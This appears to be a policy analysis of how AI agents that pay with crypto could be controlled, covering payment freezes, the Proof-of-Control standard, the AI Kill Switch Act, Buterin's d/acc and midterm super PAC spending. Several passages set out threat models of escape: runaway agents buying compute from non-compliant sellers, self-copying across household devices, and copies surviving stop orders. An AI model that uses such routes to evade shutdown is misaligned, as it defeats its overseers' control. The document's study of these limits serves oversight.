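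Individual validators can leave a payment out of the blocks they produce. If a share *s* of them refuse it, the payment waits for 1/(1 − *s*) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a boycott by 90% of its validators would delay a payment by about two minutes, and one by 99% by about 20 minutes. To keep the payment out permanently, a majority would also have to reject every block that contained it, which would disrupt the network for all users. Some smaller blockchains have few validators, who could more easily act together.

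Sellers of computing have the most direct power over an agent, since they can switch off the machine it runs on. The developer of a closed model can also close the account an agent uses to access it. An agent running an open model doesn't need such an account, but it still needs chips. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a growing market of AI services and cloud companies that accept crypto. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, observes that regulators writing rules for crypto did not expect people to buy AI computing with tokens, or software to make payments with no human involved.

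A shutdown system would therefore most need the cooperation of sellers of computing, who are numerous and scattered around the world. Next in importance would be Circle and Tether, the two issuers that could freeze most of the money that agents use today. Exchanges would help with agents that need dollars at some point, but validators would add little.

All of these firms would first have to know which customer or address belonged to the agent. Blockchain addresses carry no names, and a mistaken freeze could shut down a legitimate business. The law is also unclear about whom to pursue. Prosecutors could charge the developers in the Tornado Cash cases, but Allen and colleagues note that it is uncertain whom a law aimed at operators would reach if no human directs an agent's transactions.

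### Proof of control

Some people in the crypto sector want to help keep agents under control. The Advanced AI Society, a non-profit, is developing a standard called Proof-of-Control that would require agents to produce evidence that they stayed within their limits. According to Roberts, the society's chief executive, Tricia Wang, argues that human approval of each action won't work once agents carry out trillions of transactions. Without better evidence, the public has to trust either the developers or an outside evaluator such as METR.

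The society introduced version 0.1 of the standard on 23 September. The event page, LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), describes evidence that links an agent to a known operator and covers six areas: provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security. Anyone should be able to check this evidence without special access to the operator's systems. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's branch for blockchains and related technology, hosts the standard as a "community lab".

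Ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs might help outsiders check an AI agent's payments. Suppose a hospital lets its purchasing agent pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $5,000 at a time. The agent can't alter the software that records each payment and puts a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's records on a blockchain. If somebody changed a record later, the records would no longer match the fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof could then show an insurer that all 400 of the day's payments obeyed both rules, without revealing the suppliers or the amounts.

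Evidence of an agent's authorization needs to be current as well as accurate. *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, a post by insumermodel, gives the example of an agent that receives a 90-day access key for a project that ends on the third day. The key keeps working for another 87 days, and a thief could use it. The post recommends checking the agent's permission at every request, so that revoking it takes effect immediately.

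Insumermodel, which sells such checks, is one of many businesses that could profit from the standard. The society joined LF Decentralized Trust in April alongside Matter Labs, which develops zero-knowledge technology, and companies that sell digital identity tools, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026). The society's board chair, Sheila Warren, was the founding chief executive of the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry alliance, according to her University of Colorado Boulder speaker page.

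Michael Casey, another of the society's leaders, also founded a company that runs events promoting "proofs of human authority for AI agents", according to the online biography *Michael Casey*. In 2024 he became chairman of the Decentralized AI Society, which eight crypto projects had founded to keep large technology companies from monopolising AI, as CoinDesk's *Decentralized AI Society Launched to Fight Tech Giants Who 'Own the Regulators'* (2024) reported.

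Roberts concedes that a sceptic could call proof of control self-serving. He answers that the advisory board also includes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky, and that both are selective about what they endorse. He is also impressed that the Linux Foundation hosts the standard.

The foundation also hosts competing projects, so its support is weaker evidence than it sounds. One rival is TRACE, a standard for records that an agent's hardware authenticates. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Rudra (2026) explains in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that the Agent Name Service, which joined the foundation in November, lets an agent prove its identity, much as a certificate does for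 a website. If hardware companies can supply trustworthy records themselves, the market for blockchain-based ones may be small.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof that an action was authorised doesn't show that the action was safe. The hospital's agent could order the wrong drug from an approved supplier for $4,000, and its proof would still be valid. A developer can also authorise something dangerous. The standard can show that an agent obeyed its limits, but people still have to set those limits well.

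The cryptography also has limits. Allen and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof about a program doesn't show that the agent at the other end is running that program. Sealed hardware can show which program is running, but the person checking has to know what the program contains, and many companies keep their code secret. Allen and colleagues suggest putting an AI auditor inside the sealed hardware, where it could read the secret code and release only a verdict. They don't know how reliable such an auditor would be against code designed to fool it. METR's experience using AI models to read OpenAI's records is not encouraging.

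Agents outside the scheme produce no proofs, so it would affect them only if the businesses they dealt with refused to serve them. If 95 out of 100 sellers of computing demanded a proof, a runaway agent could still buy from the other five. The scheme's effect also depends on what each check requires. In insumermodel's design, when an agent pays for something, "the payment is the authorization". That may suit a shop, but an agent with enough money in its wallet would pass the check even if it had no living owner.

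Proof of control is therefore most useful for agents whose operators want to keep them under control. It would help a bank notice that its agent had gone wrong, or help an insurer determine who was at fault.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the records, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

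Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Lieu describes the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". He argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. His office says the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June was awkward.

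According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of compute, and they could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine for one day would equal about two weeks of revenue from the model. A company earning much more than $20 million a day from its model could afford to pay for a while, but it would be openly defying the government.

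Supporters include ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, compares the bill to brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. According to his office, Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Tom's Hardware, the government's power would apply when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The July attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, so coverage would depend largely on whether the law counted internal use as deployment. A company also can't use a kill switch in time if, like OpenAI, it learns of an attack days later.

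A developer's off switch works best on the developer's own computers. It can't recall an open model that somebody has downloaded, or shut down an agent running that model on rented chips. To control those, the government would need to work through cloud providers and stablecoin issuers.

Even all of them together might not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, says no existing technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work, according to *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, Head Topics' summary of a Guardian article. He is especially worried about a model that copied itself across household devices and no longer needed a data centre. Such a model would also have no computing bill, so freezing its money would not stop it. This would be harder for today's largest models, which need far more memory than a household device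 has, but smaller models keep improving.

Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, adds that a kill switch relies on a clear process for stopping an activity. Agents interact quickly with people, other agents and many connected systems, so it may not be obvious what to switch off.

Sending a stop order also doesn't guarantee that it worked. Abak (2026) points out in a draft technical document, *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, that a record of the order doesn't show that every system received or applied it. A missing reply doesn't show that the order failed to arrive. If an agent had 50 copies, and each had an independent 99% chance of receiving and obeying the order, all 50 would stop only about 60% of the time. One surviving copy could make more, so the operator would have to confirm that every copy had stopped.

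## Why parts of the crypto sector oppose central control

Any working off switch for AI gives power to the people who control it, and some prominent figures in crypto fear those people about as much as they fear the AI. Vitalik Buterin shares this worry, although he has proposed a worldwide off switch. In March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had become rich through his donation.

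### Buterin's break with the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of all their tokens so they could use his name in their advertising. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected a crash and hurried to get rid of them. CryptoPotato reports that he exchanged some for ether, which he donated, and split the rest between an Indian medical charity and the institute. The institute raised about $500 million from its share, though Buterin had thought it would manage to sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*.

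The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had shown Buterin a plan to reduce several dangers to humanity, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. It later concentrated on political and cultural campaigns about AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reported that posts on X kept linking him to the institute's policies, and that he replied that his donation did not mean he endorsed them.

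Buterin objects mainly to the institute's methods. He fears that large, well-funded political campaigns cause backlashes and solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile". On biological safety, for example, he says the institute mostly wants AI models and DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests. People can get around a model's refusals by tricking or retraining it. He expects that supporters of this approach would then want to ban open-source AI, and would finally back one "good-guy" company to dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up.

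A government could stop after the first step he describes, but that step does create pressure for the second. If anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, people who rely on safeguards will want fewer open models.

According to Buterin, the institute answered that circumstances had changed since 2021, that AI was advancing quickly, and that somebody had to counter the lobbying money of the large AI companies. In September, after world leaders called for control of frontier AI, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the institute in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

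Buterin prefers to fund technology that protects people regardless of what AI companies do. He has committed about $40 million to biological defence, cybersecurity and secure hardware, according to iProUP. He and the institute still agree on some things. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute supports, for uniting people around keeping humans in charge. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Defensive technology takes years to build and spread, so relying on it is a weak plan for anyone who expects superintelligence sooner.

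### What d/acc means

Buterin's alternative came from a disagreement with Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in both crypto and AI. In his "techno-optimist manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen claimed that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has greatly improved human life, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that people chasing profit won't automatically choose the right direction.

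D/acc stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin favours those that help defenders more than attackers and that work without a trusted central authority. An air filter, for example, removes an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and works under any government.

Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped small self-governing communities survive there. Where attacking is easier, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who then stays in power. Buterin explains the programme by removing one part at a time:

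| What someone leaves out | The approach that remains | Buterin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | everybody builds powerful AI as fast as possible | attackers gain too, and AI could end up with more power than people |
| Decentralisation | a trusted authority keeps everyone safe | the authority may be the source of the danger |
| Acceleration | the world slows technology down | people lose its benefits, and whoever cheats pulls ahead |

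Buterin proposes a soft pause, although the last row looks like an argument against it. He says slowing down can work for a while, as nuclear non-proliferation has, and he wants the pause to last only a year or two so that people can build defences. A pause could also protect decentralisation by helping to prevent an AI catastrophe, after which people would probably accept a powerful protector.

### When the authority is the danger

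Buterin's main evidence against central authorities is the Covid pandemic. He points out that several governments funded risky virus research that may have caused it, though its origin remains disputed. He adds that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and when everybody follows the same authority, its mistakes affect them all.

AI could concentrate power even without regulation. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computers became smaller and more widespread after the 1970s, whereas AI improves by using more chips, data and electricity in ever larger data centres. Only a few companies may be able to afford the best systems. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) worries that companies controlling access to the most advanced AI begin to see themselves as its governors. He wants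 open science to spread that power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also warns that an uncontrolled race could end in "permanent techno-oligarchy", but concludes that the United States and China should regulate AI together. People on both sides dislike concentrated power, but they disagree about whether a control system would add to it.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist from outside the crypto sector, makes one of the clearest cases for having many competing AIs. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that defenders need broad access to AI to secure their own systems, and that people could use one company's model to check another's. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction.

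The case for decentralisation depends on how good the defences against catastrophe are when dangerous models arrive. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with their AI in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year, so a single authority with a 2% yearly chance of disastrous abuse would be safer. But if better defences stopped nine out of ten catastrophes and did nothing against an abusive authority, the risk from the 100 organisations would fall to about 1%, and the authority would be the greater danger.

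### Armies, emergencies and approved companies

Buterin expects AI safety laws to exempt militaries, which worries him because he thinks the history of biological research shows that armed forces take frightening risks and make mistakes. This objection is strong against national laws but weaker against treaties, which can apply only to armed forces. For example, SALT limited missiles, and the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November concerns military decisions. Private companies also lead AI development, so limiting them would slow the armies that buy their models.

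People who distrust central control also fear that temporary powers will become permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators wider access to business records until the end of 2005. Congress renewed this power repeatedly, and it lapsed only in March 2020. In October 2026 Buterin warned that if governments handle the first big wave of AI dangers badly, people might face identity checks whenever they use a model, along with intrusive surveillance.

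An expiry date is the usual safeguard, but Congress could postpone the one in the 2001 law with a vote. Buterin's design has no expiry date, so a single body could prolong a pause indefinitely by refusing to sign. Manufacturers could add one by making the component stop checking signatures after, say, ten years. That date would be harder to postpone than one in a law, because governments would need new chips to extend the scheme. However, anyone planning a forbidden training run would know how long to wait.

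The worry about approved companies resembles the charge that AI developers want rules to protect them from competitors. Buterin extends the worry to countries. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the gains from AI focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. A country without a frontier developer can at least use an open model without asking permission.

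A control system could leave many open models alone by limiting only very large training runs or particular dangerous abilities. A developer may be able to publish a strong model without giving everyone the best hacking tools. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot AI's open Kimi K3 model on ExploitBench, which measures offensive hacking. It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. But Kimi K3 did better than the previous best open model, so open models may soon reach a level that governments consider dangerous. A complete halt to frontier training would also stop open developers from making stronger models, whether or not they published them.

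Buterin has suggested that legal duties should depend on how much control somebody keeps. A company that builds an AI and controls it might have to use a fifth of that control for public purposes, while someone who builds something and gives up control would have no such duty. This would protect open-source developers from many rules, but it would do little about a dangerous model that its developer had already released to everyone.

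### From slowing down to speeding up

Buterin is the best-known crypto figure who supports slowing AI. In February he wrote that Ethereum was about choosing a good direction "rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). In November he backed slower growth in data centres. In his December essay, he says that employees who think frontier work is too dangerous could resign and publicly explain why.

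Scott Alexander calls this approach "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA, and opposes it. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants cautious people to have stayed at the leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and thinks resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. Buterin distrusts well-funded political campaigns but doesn't object to individuals speaking out.

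People who build verification tools don't have to take a position on a pause. Tricia Wang's group wants agents to prove that they stayed within their limits, which would be useful however fast AI develops. Engineers from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Google and Coinbase wrote ERC-8004, a standard that helps AI agents find and review one another, pay for jobs and check the work. Such tools could give an inspector useful records, but they could also help a runaway agent find customers and earn money to keep itself running.

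Accelerationists want AI to advance as quickly as possible, and some also want it decentralised. Buterin complains that a few of these call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Political groups backed by Andreessen's firm use milder language than his manifesto. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for the AI group Leading the Future, talks of "embracing innovation" alongside responsible policies, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Geoff Vetter, a spokesman for the crypto group Fairshake, told new members of Congress after the November elections that they could "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress".

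### What the money bought in the midterms

Fairshake and Leading the Future are networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited money and spend it on advertisements but may not give it to candidates. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and in favour of friendly ones in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI investors copied the model in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz is one of Fairshake's main backers, and the firm's two founders each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

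| Network | Backers | What it wants | Largest contest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | laws favourable to crypto | $56.5 million against Sherrod Brown, who won |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | light national AI rules that override state laws | over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost |
| Public First | donors including Dario Amodei | stronger AI safeguards | about $15 million for Bores |

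Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 midterms. Crypto committees spent more than $176 million (CryptoPotato, *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*, 2026), and AI committees, including Public First, spent $79 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Critics of AI have had large sums too. The Future of Life Institute raised $500 million from Buterin's tokens, twice what the crypto and AI super PACs spent combined.

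In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the committees' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The worst defeat was in Ohio, where crypto groups had spent $40 million in 2024 to help remove Brown from the Senate. In 2026 they spent $64 million against him, and he won by about four percentage points.

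By 4 November, with several races not yet called, Fairshake had wins in 29 of the 34 races it spent on, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. Most of those wins were in safe seats. The committees did better in primaries, getting the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats by White's count in *Election results*. But even a win could achieve little. Leading the Future opposed Bores because he co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and the Democrat who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety.

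It is hard to tell how much AI or crypto contributed to the defeats, because voters turned against the president's party across the country. But in exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. AI committees seem to have noticed this, since only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, and Sam Altman said the next month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

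The committees can still influence Congress without winning close elections. A legislator who has seen millions of dollars of attack ads run against a colleague may avoid the subject of AI safety. Crypto money also helped elect the Congress that passed a law promoting stablecoins, although the Senate rejected the industry's next big bill, the Clarity Act, in September. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, puts the crypto committees' total funds at about $260 million, which would leave them roughly $85 million for the 2028 campaign. But crypto and AI are separate issues in Congress, and a member who votes for stablecoins may still vote to limit the training of frontier AI models.

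### The fall in AI tokens

Investors in AI tokens have a more direct interest in the technology's future. These tokens belong to networks that sell computing power, run agents or pay people to train models. Seven of the largest fell by an average of 29.7% in the 30 days to 9 November, while bitcoin fell 10.7%, according to Frances. Worldcoin lost 43.2%, while Render lost the least, at 17.1%. AI tokens were worth a total of $18.9 billion, less than three times the value of Hut 8's single data-centre lease.

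Frances links the fall to stock-market doubts about AI spending and, for the tokens of networks that sell computing, to local bans on data centres. One month of prices isn't enough to separate these causes. A pause also might not hurt every network. If Buterin's scheme stopped industrial chips but left gaming cards running, customers would have few alternatives to networks that rent out gaming cards. Their owners might welcome such a pause but oppose extending it to consumer hardware.

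### Whose help a control system needs

A control system needs cryptographers more than it needs any particular blockchain. Hardware companies can supply trustworthy records without tokens, but governments that distrust one another will want outsiders to design the proofs and try to break them. Buterin's suspicion of authorities is useful here because he looks for ways the people in charge could cheat, and governments can't get this kind of work by issuing orders.

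Governments have more power over companies, such as stablecoin issuers and the mining companies that rent sites to AI developers. These companies can hardly ignore the rules, even if they dislike them.

A control system could work for now without the cooperation of the token networks that train models, because they use so little of the world's compute. It doesn't need the approval of accelerationist investors either, unless they persuade Congress to block the necessary laws. Their poor election results in November make that less likely, but an agreement that depended on American law would face their campaign spending again in 2028.
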